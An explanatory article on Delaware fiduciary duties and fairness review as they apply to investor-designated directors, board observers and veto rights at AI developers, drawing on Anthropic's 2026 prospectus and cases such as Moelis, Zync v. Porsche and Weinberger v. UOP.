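# Director duties and fairness review at AI developers with investor-designated board members

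## What directors owe a company, and how AI developers are owned

In the United States, the directors who sit on a company's board owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for the company and its stockholders as a whole, regardless of the directors' own interests or who gave them their seats. When a stockholder sues over a board decision, the judge usually defers largely to the directors who made it. If the directors or a dominant stockholder stood to gain from the decision, the judge may also examine whether the deal was fair, which lawyers call fairness review. These rules matter at companies that build advanced AI because those companies raise enormous sums from investors, some of whom choose directors, and because several of the largest investors also do business with the companies they fund.

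### Boards, officers and stockholders

Under the *Directors and Officers* subchapter of the Delaware Code, a corporation's board manages its business or directs the people who do. Directors must be human beings, need not own stock, and normally act by majority vote. Officers, such as the chief executive and finance chief, run the company from day to day, and the board ordinarily appoints and supervises them. One person can be both a director and an officer. Dario Amodei, for example, is a director and the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

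Stockholders own the shares but do not manage the company. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for working lawyers, lists a stockholder's two fundamental rights as electing directors and selling their shares. Stockholders also vote on a few fundamental transactions, but they have to negotiate for any further rights, such as a veto. In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, ruled that stockholders cannot give themselves the power to hire and fire officers by rewriting the bylaws, even if they have the votes to do so. A majority holder who wants a new chief executive has to replace the directors first and leave the choice to the new board.

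By default, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director at any time. But a company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, can give one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and then only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. An investor that buys all of that class therefore chooses who fills those seats.

### Care and loyalty

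The duty of care, one of the two parts of fiduciary duty, concerns how directors decide. They must inform themselves of the material facts and look critically at what management tells them. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, judges consider how long the directors had, what they read and whether they took expert advice. The board of an AI developer would have a duty-of-care problem if it approved a ten-year, $100 billion computing contract on a half-hour call, without papers and without anyone asking what happens if demand falls. If the board had studied the terms and taken advice, being wrong about demand would not create that problem.

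Liability is still hard to establish, because judges generally look for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Delaware also lets a company exempt directors in its charter from personally paying damages for breaches of care. A charter cannot do this for breaches of loyalty, which is largely why lawsuits against directors tend to be about loyalty.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to serve the company's interests. A director breaches it by steering the AI developer into paying inflated rent to a data-centre business that the director partly owns, or by trading on the company's confidential information. Directors can also breach it without enriching themselves. They may not have the company break the law to make money, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it has policies for complying with the rules that apply to it.

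In an ordinary corporation, directors have to aim at long-term value for stockholders. The Court of Chancery restated this duty in *Drakes Landing*, a July 2026 decision. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) summarises the ruling. Stockholders are the "residual claimants", meaning they receive whatever remains after the company has paid everyone with a contract. Directors may look after employees, customers or the public, but only as a means to long-term stockholder value.

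Two other kinds of company found among AI developers work differently. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic is one, and its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. A non-profit corporation has no stockholders to receive its profits, so its directors serve its mission. A non-profit controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

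### How judges review a decision, and why Delaware

Delaware judges use three standards of review. Under the business judgement rule, the judge presumes that the directors were informed, loyal and acting in good faith, and leaves the decision alone even if it turned out badly. Under enhanced scrutiny, used mainly for sales of control, the judge asks whether the board acted reasonably. Under entire fairness, the defendants must show that both the process and the price were fair. The choice of standard depends mostly on who had a personal stake in the decision, and it often largely determines the outcome of the case.

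The standards come from Delaware law. Practical Law concentrates on Delaware because a majority of Fortune 500 companies incorporate there and because its law on fiduciary duties is well established and widely followed elsewhere. The law of the state where a company incorporates governs the relations among its directors, officers and stockholders, wherever its offices are. Anthropic, for example, is based in San Francisco but is a Delaware corporation. Elon Musk's companies are the main exception among AI developers. SpaceX, which now includes his AI business, is a Texas corporation.

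Judges developed most of Delaware's fiduciary law case by case, and it applies in addition to the statute. A judge tests a board's act first against the statute, the charter and the bylaws, and then against the directors' duties. A deal can therefore pass the first test and still be a breach of duty. Companies have little room to contract out of the second test, since a charter clause removing a director's duties has no effect unless a statute allows it.

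### Common stock, preferred stock and convertible notes

The stockholders as a whole may include people who want quite different things. Founders and employees usually hold common stock, while venture investors usually hold preferred stock, whose contractual terms give it priority over common stock. The most important of those terms is the liquidation preference, the amount that preferred holders receive in a sale before common holders receive anything.

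Suppose an investor has paid $100 million for "non-participating" preferred stock in a start-up. If the company is sold, the investor can either take the first $100 million of the proceeds or convert the stock into 20% of the common stock, but not both. A buyer now offers $120 million for the company. If the board refuses, the company has a 50% chance of selling later for $300 million and a 50% chance of ending up worthless.

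| | Sell now for $120 million | Refuse, and sell for $300 million or nothing (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred holder | $100 million | $50 million |
| Common holders | $20 million | $100 million |
| Everyone together | $120 million | $150 million |

On average, the company is worth more if the board refuses to sell, but the preferred holder loses half its money by waiting. A director who works for that investor therefore has a reason to sell. The disagreement shrinks as the price rises. Above $500 million, 20% of the company is worth more than the preference, so the investor converts to common stock and all shareholders split the proceeds in proportion to their stakes.

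AI developers issue this kind of stock. Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, reports that Anthropic raised $41.29 billion in May 2026 by selling Series H-1 preferred stock at a valuation of $965 billion. It lists the stock's terms as a preference of one times the price paid, one-for-one conversion into common and no participation. If Anthropic had then sold itself for half that valuation, those investors could have claimed their $41 billion back, or converted their shares and received roughly half as much. Preferred stock normally converts into common when a company lists on an exchange, so this conflict arises mainly at private companies.

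A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. Until the swap, the lender is a creditor and stands ahead of every stockholder, preferred or common. A lender whose notes convert cheaply into shares of a company that has soared in value hardly cares about repayment, though, and behaves much more like a stockholder. Amazon is in that position at Anthropic. In October 2026 it held about $6.2 billion of notes that could convert into 1.84 billion shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. At the $83 a share that Anthropic charged the public in November, those shares would be worth about $153 billion. (A cap of 12% on Amazon's ownership limits how much it can convert, but Amazon can waive the cap.)

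Such notes can also produce large losses on paper. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributed $72.4 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The company had become more valuable, so the shares it had promised to hand over were worth more. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, though very little of it was cash.

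### Investors that are also suppliers, resellers and rivals

Plenty of start-ups have preferred stock and convertible notes. AI developers differ in how much money they need and in who can provide it.

Anthropic's figures are the best available because it published a prospectus on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held about $132 billion of that in cash and short-term investments.

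Anthropic needs capital because of what it has promised to buy. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported from the amended prospectus that by 30 September 2026 the company had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. Revenue for that quarter was $17 billion. At that pace, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, and the $69.8 billion due within twelve months equals slightly more than one year's revenue. The comparison is harsh because revenue had grown 47% from the previous quarter and much of the capacity will arrive years from now. Still, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that the five biggest contracts alone will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter rate.

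Few investors can put in money on that scale, and many of those that can are sellers of computing power. When Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, the offering and a private sale of shares alongside it raised more than $107 billion, the largest such fundraising in history according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists the buyers in the $26 billion private sale as AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing power.

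Amazon, Google (which Alphabet owns) and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Their cloud businesses resell Claude, billing the customer, keeping a fee and passing the rest to Anthropic. All three also develop their own AI models. Anthropic described them in the prospectus as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

Anthropic's dependence on the three companies has grown quickly. Sales through their clouds made up 11% of its revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Amazon and Google alone accounted for 47% in 2025, and Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculated that the clouds kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic has also committed to buy at least $114.5 billion of capacity from Google through 2033, $110 billion from Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion from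 Microsoft, according to the October 2026 prospectus. It owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity.

Anthropic presented the arrangement as an advantage because the cloud companies' sales forces reach customers that it could not easily reach alone. It also warned that these companies can see its pricing and commercial terms and might favour their own models. OpenAI has similar ties. Cloud platforms also sell its models, and in June 2026 City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* described Microsoft as OpenAI's most important backer.

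This matters for directors' duties because an investor that is also a supplier can profit when the developer overpays it. A venture fund that owns 9% of a developer gains only when the developer's stock gains. Amazon's economic stake in Anthropic was also roughly 9% in October 2026, before counting its notes. If Anthropic overpaid Amazon by a dollar for computing, Amazon would lose about nine cents as a stockholder and collect the whole dollar as a supplier. Counting the notes would raise the loss somewhat, but it would still be far less than a dollar.

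Amazon has strong financial reasons to keep Anthropic healthy. Its holding was worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, and Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic position in the first quarter of 2026. But on a particular contract, price or choice of whose chips to use, Amazon's interests can conflict with those of Anthropic's other stockholders, and the sums are large.

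How much such a conflict affects the board depends on the rights attached to the investment. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and according to NDTV Profit, Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at board meetings. No Anthropic director owes their position to Amazon, and Amazon has to protect its interests through its contracts.

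## How investors obtain board seats, observer rights and vetoes

Investors usually negotiate for a board seat, observer rights or a veto before they invest, and these rights go into the company's charter or a contract. The charter is public, binds every stockholder and takes a stockholder vote to change, while a contract binds only those who sign it and can stay confidential at a private company.

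### Three routes to a board seat

A charter clause is the most secure way for investors to obtain a board seat. If the charter gives the holders of Series C preferred stock one seat, the founders cannot remove that seat without changing the charter, and drafters can make such a change difficult. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on the charter the company had before its public offering, changing the special shares through which a trust elects directors required approval from at least 75% of the board as well as a stockholder vote.

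The right lasts only as long as the class of stock does, so it usually ends when the preferred stock converts at a public offering. Many charters end it earlier if the investors have sold or converted most of their shares.

Several funds often buy the same series of stock, and a charter clause alone would not determine which of them fills the series' board seat. The founders and main investors therefore sign a voting agreement, promising to vote their shares for particular people. They might agree on two directors chosen by the founders, two chosen by the lead investors and one outsider acceptable to both. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) describes a dispute between Zync, a start-up, and a Porsche investment company that had the right under a voting agreement to fill one of Zync's three board seats. These agreements normally end at a public offering, since the new stockholders have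 not signed them.

A contractual designation right is the company's own promise to nominate the investor's candidate and ask stockholders to vote for that person. The right can survive a public offering, and it often shrinks as the investor's holding falls. For example, an investor might get two nominees above 20% of the stock, one above 10% and none below 5%. The right is weaker than a charter clause in one respect, because stockholders can still vote the nominee down.

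A director designated by an investor is a full director with the same duties as the rest of the board, however the investor obtained the seat. The investor, as a stockholder, can generally vote its own shares as it likes. But if it has the right to fill a majority of the board seats, Delaware's statute treats it as a controlling stockholder, and a court may scrutinize its dealings with the company much more closely.

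The number of board seats investors hold tends to depend on how much money a start-up has already raised. *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, by the economists Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko, uses data from the early 2000s to 2017 on the boards of roughly 7,000 American start-ups backed by venture capital. After the first financing, founders and other executives typically controlled the board. Independent directors, who were neither executives nor investors, tended to join around the second financing. At that stage, usually neither the executives nor the investors had a majority, so the independent directors held the tie-breaking vote. Investors typically gained control in later rounds.

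Ewens and Malenko conclude that independent directors at first largely mediate between founders and investors, and later act more as advisers. This is plausible, but they infer it partly from who sat on the boards and when. Start-ups do not publish their board votes, and an "independent" director whom the lead investor proposed may not be very independent.

### Spark Capital's seat at Anthropic

Anthropic went through many more financings than a typical start-up, and by design its investors did not take over the board. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* reports that no venture firm owned more than 2% of the company shortly before its offering, and that Anthropic had told investors it wanted to keep each of them below that level so that none had outsized control.

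In May 2023 the venture firm Spark Capital led Anthropic's $450 million Series C financing, and Yasmin Razavi, a general partner at Spark, joined the board, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $450M from Spark, Google, Salesforce* (2023). Google and Salesforce's venture arm also invested in the round, but the seat went to the lead investor. Spark invested $75 million, according to HotNews.ro's *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi*.

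Razavi kept her seat through the November 2026 offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, drawing on the draft prospectus, named her as one of six directors. After the listing, HotNews.ro and The Currency described her as the only outside investor on the board.

The basis for Razavi's seat has probably changed, though. Spark "gained board representation" by leading the Series C, according to *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters article published by KSL. The share structure that Anthropic adopted for its offering has no class reserved for Spark or for venture investors generally. A trust elects a majority of the directors, and the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote for the remaining seats, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Spark might still have a contractual right to nominate a director, although reports on the prospectus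 mention none. Even then, the founders could outvote everyone else. Razavi therefore now seems to hold her seat with the founders' consent, whatever rights Spark had in 2023.

Her position also shows that board seats can be only loosely tied to the size of an investor's stake. The Financial Times valued Spark's stake at about $11 billion after the listing, roughly half of one percent of a $2 trillion company.

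### Observers and information rights

Some investors want to know what the board is discussing without taking on a director's responsibilities. A board observer may attend meetings and receive the board papers but has no vote. The right usually comes from a contract with the company, which usually also lets the company exclude the observer or withhold documents when the board is taking legal advice or discussing a matter on which the investor has a conflict. The observer's right nearly always ends at a public offering, because a listed company cannot easily give one stockholder inside information that the others lack.

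An observer owes the company none of a director's duties. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court held that two observers were not liable to investors for a misleading share offering, although directors would have been. The observers could not vote, stockholders could not remove them, and they were loyal to the firm that had placed them there. An observer's obligations are mostly contractual, chiefly a promise of confidentiality, and insider trading law applies to observers as it does to anyone else.

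When an investor is also a competitor, the developer has less protection against a board observer than against a director. A director who passes the developer's chip plans to a rival breaches the duty of loyalty, while an observer who does the same breaches a contract only if its terms cover the disclosure, so those terms need careful drafting.

Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI is the best-known example among AI developers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft, by far the company's largest backer, almost no warning. Altman returned within days, and OpenAI then announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that the observer was Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president.

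Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, after about eight months, writing to OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that the role was no longer necessary. Competition regulators in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership at the time, and most industry commentators thought this was at least part of the reason. American antitrust law also restricts competitors from sharing directors. Apple had reportedly been about to get an observer too, but OpenAI said it would have no board observers and would instead brief its main partners and investors at regular meetings. Microsoft could therefore no longer observe the board's deliberations, but it kept a good deal of access.

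Information rights give an investor less than an observer seat does, but they are far more common. The company promises to send larger investors its annual and quarterly accounts and its budget, and often to let them inspect its books. In return, the investors must keep what they learn confidential. Companies frequently limit these rights for competitors or refuse them altogether. The rights end when the company goes public and has to publish its accounts. A supplier may learn as much through its business with the company. Amazon, for example, knows how much computing Anthropic buys from it.

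### Vetoes

A protective provision lets an investor, or the holders of a class of stock, block particular decisions. In a preferred-stock charter, these typically include issuing stock that ranks ahead of the investors' own, changing the charter to their disadvantage, taking on large debts, paying dividends and selling the company.

Veto rights can give a small investment a lot of leverage. Suppose a developer's Series B investors put in $300 million, and the developer now needs $10 billion for computing power. The new investors insist on stock that ranks ahead of everyone else's. If the Series B holders can veto such stock, the company cannot close the financing without their consent, and they can ask for something in return. Lawyers limit this problem by having all the preferred stock vote as one group, so no single early round can hold up the company. The veto normally ends when the preferred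 stock converts at a public offering, as does the class right to elect a director.

An investor that uses its own veto may generally consider its own interests, but a director may not, even if the contract gives the veto to the director personally. Mayer Brown therefore advises investors to hold vetoes directly, and warns that an investor can be liable for pushing its director to use one against the company. An investor also may not use its own veto maliciously, to wreck the company for reasons unconnected with the investment. In *Basho* (2018), the Court of Chancery found that a venture investor had used its blocking rights to cut off a start-up's other funding, which gave it enough control over the resulting financing to owe fiduciary duties itself.

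### The *Moelis* litigation

For years lawyers also put vetoes into stockholder agreements, which are contracts between the company and one or more of its stockholders. These agreements are quicker to adopt than a charter clause because the board can sign one without a stockholder vote. But it was not clear whether the board had the power to give up so much of its authority by contract.

Ken Moelis, the founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, had such an agreement. When the company went public in 2014, it agreed to get his approval before taking any of 18 kinds of action. HSF Kramer (2026) describes these as sweeping approval rights over most company decisions. The agreement also covered the size of the board, its committees and his right to designate a majority of the directors. In 2023 a Florida pension fund that owned shares sued, relying on section 141(a) of the Delaware statute,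 under which the board manages the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise.

In February 2024 the Court of Chancery agreed with most of the fund's case. It struck down the approval rights and several of the terms about the board, but left Moelis the basic right to name candidates. The court reasoned that the agreement went well beyond an ordinary commercial contract and set out who governed the company. Moelis could have had much the same vetoes by putting them in the charter instead of a private contract, for example as terms of a special class of preferred stock.

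The decision alarmed companies and investors with similar agreements, and the legislature responded within months. Section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024, lets a company agree with current or prospective stockholders not to take specified actions, or to get someone's approval first. The company must receive something in exchange, and the contract is unenforceable to the extent that it conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful if it were in the charter.

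That last condition limits a contract to terms that a charter could contain. A charter may require the consent of Series C holders before the company issues new stock, so a contract may now do so as well. A charter cannot excuse people from liability for acting in bad faith, so Mayer Brown doubts that an investor can protect itself by contract from responsibility for a designated director's bad faith. Directors who sign or later comply with such an agreement still owe their ordinary duties.

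Supporters of the amendment that added section 122(18) said it restored what dealmakers had always assumed. Many law professors opposed it, partly because it lets boards bypass a stockholder vote. Public investors can read a charter before they buy and must approve most changes to it, but under section 122(18) a board can later give an investor a veto over the company's main decisions without asking the other stockholders. The critics seem right that this weakens stockholders' protection, though the loss matters more at listed companies than at start-ups, where the main stockholders usually take part in the negotiations.

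On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Court of Chancery on appeal because the fund had waited too long to sue. The delay mattered only if the agreement was "voidable", because a "void" agreement can be challenged however late. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, a term is void only if the company could not lawfully have achieved the same thing by any means. Moelis's vetoes could have gone into the charter, so they were at most voidable. The court then applied a three-year limit by analogy, counted from 2014, and found the fund about six years late. It also rejected the argument that the agreement broke the law anew each day, and threw out a $6 million award of lawyers' fees, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*.

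The Supreme Court did not decide whether the vetoes had originally been valid, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that it also avoided the substance of the new amendment. Section 122(18) therefore matters more to an investor negotiating with an AI developer today than the appeal, which mainly helps people with older agreements. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) expects the ruling to make challenges to an agreement's wording harder in practice, and stockholders who buy shares in a later offering may find that the three-year period for bringing a claim has already ended.

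Some companies have limited these vetoes by agreement. In the Delaware Supreme Court case *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner*, another dispute over holders' approval rights, an agreement let the company act without the holders' consent if its independent directors decided unanimously and in good faith that the action was in the company's best interest.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon has invested much more money in Anthropic than Spark has, but it has far fewer formal rights. It has no vote, board seat or board observer. Google's shares also lack votes. Both companies hold Class N stock, which Anthropic designed mainly for strategic partners. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when a holder such as Amazon transfers them to an unaffiliated buyer.

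Reports of Amazon's stake in Anthropic look contradictory. The October prospectus put a 12% cap on Amazon's ownership. In November, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported from an amended filing that Amazon would hold 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the offering and a concurrent private placement. Amazon would hold 23.8% if it converted all its notes. Yet Amazon had "elected not to waive" the cap, and Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the cap is still 12%.

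The most likely explanation is that the percentages are based on different share counts. Amazon was due to hold 1.92 billion shares. If that is 14.7% of the stock, Anthropic has about 13.1 billion shares in issue. But Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* put the company's value at about $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, which implies nearly 18 billion shares, presumably including shares promised to employees and lenders but not yet issued. Amazon's holding is only 10.7% of that total. A cap based on this broader count could stop Amazon from converting more notes while it already owned 14.7% of the shares in issue. Alternatively, the cap might exempt some of Amazon's shares. The reports do not give its exact definition.

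The same difference probably explains most of the apparent jump from about 9% in October. Amazon's notes covered 1.84 billion shares in October and about 1.56 billion after the offering, so Amazon converted notes into only about 280 million shares, or roughly 2% of the company.

Class N holders vote where the law requires it. Delaware law gives even a non-voting class a separate vote on charter amendments that would adversely change that class's rights. Amazon was due to hold 33.9% of Class N after the offering and Google 31.6%, so they could block such an amendment together but not individually.

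## Whom an investor-designated director serves

A designated director owes the duties of care and loyalty to the company and all its stockholders, not to the investor who filled the seat. As Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014), in *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors*, explain, Delaware judges have consistently rejected the idea of a "constituency director" who sits on the board to look after one group. (J. Travis Laster is a judge on the Court of Chancery, and John Mark Zeberkiewicz is a Delaware lawyer.)

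The rule can hurt the investors who chose the director. In *Guilbeau v. Footprint* (April 2026), holders of a company's Class A preferred stock had picked a director who then joined the rest of the board in reducing and finally eliminating the class's special rights. The holders argued that their agreement with the company implicitly required the director to protect them. According to Mayer Brown, the court disagreed because such a promise would have required the director to serve two sets of interests that could easily diverge.

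Directors sometimes oppose the investor that nominated them. When Air Products was trying to buy its competitor Airgas, it got three of its nominees elected to the Airgas board. They questioned the other directors, asked for their own lawyers and another financial adviser, and then agreed with the rest of the board that Air Products was offering too little.

A designated director may still listen to the investor. In *DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas* (April 2026), a family fight over the company behind the Market Basket supermarkets, the chief executive complained that three outside directors were serving his sisters, who had elected them. After a trial, the court found that some of the directors had consulted the sisters, but that the directors had acted in good faith for the company. It upheld their decision to remove the chief executive.

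Laster decided both of these 2026 cases and several others on designated directors. The basic rule is much older, and the Delaware Supreme Court has endorsed it, but some finer points rest on one trial judge's reasoning.

### Directors with two loyalties

Many designated directors are partners or employees of the investor, and therefore owe it a duty of loyalty too. Lawyers call them dual fiduciaries. The two duties can conflict when the interests of the company and the investor differ. A company can last indefinitely, and its directors should manage it for the long term, while a venture fund has to sell its holdings and return the money to its investors, typically after about ten years. A partner in the fund may therefore have a duty to the fund to find a buyer and a duty to the company to wait.

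The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, which owned just over half of UOP, bought the remaining shares for $21 each. Two Signal officers who also sat on UOP's board had used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, which concluded that any price up to $24 would be a good investment. They never showed the study to UOP's outside directors. Paying the extra $3 a share would have cost Signal about $17 million. The Delaware Supreme Court held that Signal had not dealt fairly with the other stockholders, and that sitting on two boards does not reduce a director's duty to either company.

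The usual advice to a director in this position is to stay out of the decision. Mayer Brown notes that a director who abstains generally cannot be liable for approving a conflicted deal, unless they helped to negotiate or promote it. But abstaining may not protect the company. Signal's designees on UOP's board abstained from the merger vote, but Signal still had the study, and UOP's outside directors did not know about it.

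Abstaining also does not help when the company cannot act without the director. A board that acts by written consent instead of meeting needs every director's signature, including those with a conflict. An investor's contract may also require its designee to approve any new stock. A designee who abstains then blocks the financing, just as a vote against it would.

### *Zync v. Porsche*

Zync, which made software for streaming video in cars, alleges that a designated director blocked its financing in this way until it ran out of money. In *Zync, Inc. v. Porsche Investments Management, S.A.*, Laster (2026) set out the allegations and refused to dismiss the case on 29 May 2026.

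Porsche's investment arm lent Zync $2.9 million through a convertible note and received 5% of Zync's stock. It also had the right to choose one of Zync's three directors, and Zync could not issue new securities without that director's approval. Porsche chose Christian Knörle, an employee who reported to Porsche executive Ulrich Thiem.

According to the complaint, Porsche began paying its instalments late in November 2020, and in December 2021 it told Zync that it had chosen a different technology. Other carmakers were still interested, but Zync needed capital to serve them. That month a venture fund signed preliminary terms for an investment that grew to $10 million, at a valuation of $40 million. Knörle said that he could not approve it without Thiem's permission. He spent months seeking instructions while one of Zync's lenders pressed for repayment. In April 2022 he said he would vote no,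 which ended the deal.

Knörle then suggested that Porsche might lend Zync $750,000, but soon cut the figure to $290,000. To move the loan forward, he asked for Zync's confidential draft contract with Mercedes, a Porsche competitor. Rana Sobhany, Zync's founder and chief executive, sent it. Porsche then demanded that she personally guarantee the loan and give Porsche a second board seat, and she refused.

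In the summer of 2022 a private equity firm offered to invest $15 million under a plan that included buying out Porsche at a premium. Sobhany and the third director approved the terms, but Knörle again refused to act without instructions. In October Porsche told the firm that Knörle could approve the deal only if the firm agreed to cover any damages he or Porsche might owe. The firm declined. Knörle resigned at the end of the month. Zync could not raise money from anyone else and shut down.

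Sobhany believes that Porsche had a "catch and kill" strategy of making small investments in promising start-ups, then using its rights to keep their technology from Porsche's competitors. Porsche replied that it would have been irrational to destroy a company that owed it money and in which it owned stock. Laster was not persuaded, because Porsche might have gained far more by denying the technology to Mercedes and BMW than it lost on a comparatively small investment. He compared this to a chess player sacrificing a piece.

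This reasoning could apply to an AI developer with an investor that is also a rival, but it weakens as the investor's stake grows. Porsche had only $2.9 million in Zync. Amazon's holding in Anthropic is worth more than $100 billion, and Amazon could hardly gain enough from Anthropic's collapse to make up for losing it.

Laster held that Zync had adequately alleged that Knörle breached his duty of loyalty. The board never formally voted on either financing, but a director can also breach the duty by deliberately stalling. He held the same for Zync's claim that Porsche aided and abetted the breach by telling Knörle what to do. To win that claim, Zync will have to prove that Porsche actually knew Knörle was breaching his duty. The Delaware Supreme Court has recently made such claims harder to bring against outside buyers of a company, who are liable only if they actively took part in the breach.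 Laster thought it unclear whether this stricter test applies to other defendants, and the answer could decide an appeal.

Porsche also relied on a clause in the voting agreement that seemed to excuse it from liability for its designee's acts. Laster found the clause ambiguous and held that, in any case, it could not cover intentional harm or bad faith. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein report in *Chancery Finds Potential Liability for Blocking Company Financings Despite Contractual Veto Rights* that three days before this ruling, the court had dismissed the claims against Thiem because his conduct had too little connection with Delaware. The court may therefore lack jurisdiction over a foreign investor's executives even when it has jurisdiction over the investor.

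Zync's allegations against Porsche and Knörle remain unproven. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in its favour, and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Zync can now gather evidence, and Porsche can try to show that Knörle honestly thought the deals were bad for Zync or that the company would have failed anyway. The most damaging detail, that Knörle acknowledged the catch-and-kill pattern, is also only an allegation so far. The opinion cites only the complaint for it, although Weinstein and colleagues describe it as court testimony. The ruling does establish, at least in the Court of Chancery, that the alleged conduct would be a breach of duty if proved.

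Porsche would have had more freedom if it had held the veto itself, because a stockholder that does not control the company can usually put its own interests first. It can vote against a merger because it needs cash, prefers another buyer or fears for its own business. But even a stockholder may not use a veto solely to harm the company, so Weinstein and colleagues advise investors to record their reasons whenever they use one.

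### What the director may tell the investor

Knörle allegedly passed Zync's Mercedes contract to Porsche. But sharing board information with an investor is not always a breach of duty. Venture fund partners routinely tell their colleagues about the companies whose boards they sit on, and Delaware judges have accepted this since 1992.

*Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) is the case lawyers usually cite. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of an investment firm that owned 13.9% of the hotel company's stock. The other directors tried to withhold information from him, partly because he planned to share it with the firm. The court ruled that a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director it has designated, when everyone understands that the director represents the stockholder.

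In *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P., et al. v. FairXchange, LLC*, Laster (2023) reasoned that when a fund's manager sits on a company's board, the fund shares his access to the company's information, because he cannot forget in one job what he learned in the other. Ira Weiss sat on the board of FairX, a futures exchange, and managed two funds that owned about 15% of it. When the crypto company Coinbase offered to buy FairX, Weiss wanted to hire a banker and look for other bidders. The other two directors began excluding him, and a group of preferred stockholders removed him the day after he formally asked for documents. The funds later went to court over the value of their shares, and FairX refused to give them the legal advice it had received while Weiss was a director. Laster ordered FairX to hand over the advice because the funds had shared Weiss's right to see it.

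Not every investor is entitled to confidential information from a director it nominated. Carl Icahn's funds owned about 1.4% of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, when they nominated Andrew Teno, who worked for another Icahn business. Illumina's stockholders elected him in 2023. Teno gave Icahn confidential board papers, including legal advice, and the funds used them in a lawsuit against the other directors. In *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al.*, Fioravanti (2024) struck the passages of the complaint that drew on those papers. He explained that a director may generally share privileged information with a stockholder if the stockholder has the power to designate the director, through a contract or its votes, or if the director controls the stockholder or owes it fiduciary duties. Neither applied to Teno, who had also agreed to a code of conduct that prohibited sharing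 the company's secrets. The Delaware Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal, according to *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, who sits on Anthropic's board, would probably meet the second test. As a general partner, she presumably owes fiduciary duties to Spark's funds, whether or not Spark still has a contractual right to her seat. Her freedom to share information would still depend on any agreement with Anthropic. Because Anthropic is now a listed company, Spark also could not trade on important information from her before it became public.

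An investor allowed to receive a company's information is not free to use it however it likes. If Spark also owned part of a rival developer, it could not pass Anthropic's plans to that rival. In *Shocking Technologies* (2012), a designated director told a potential investor that the company had no competing offers, hoping that a shortage of cash would give him more say over how it was run. The court found this disloyal, and although it later vacated the decision, Laster treats the principle as sound. Laster and Zeberkiewicz suggest that a worried company ask the investor, rather than the director, to sign a confidentiality agreement. The director already has a duty to protect the company's secrets, and asking a director to sign an agreement can look like an attempt to silence them.

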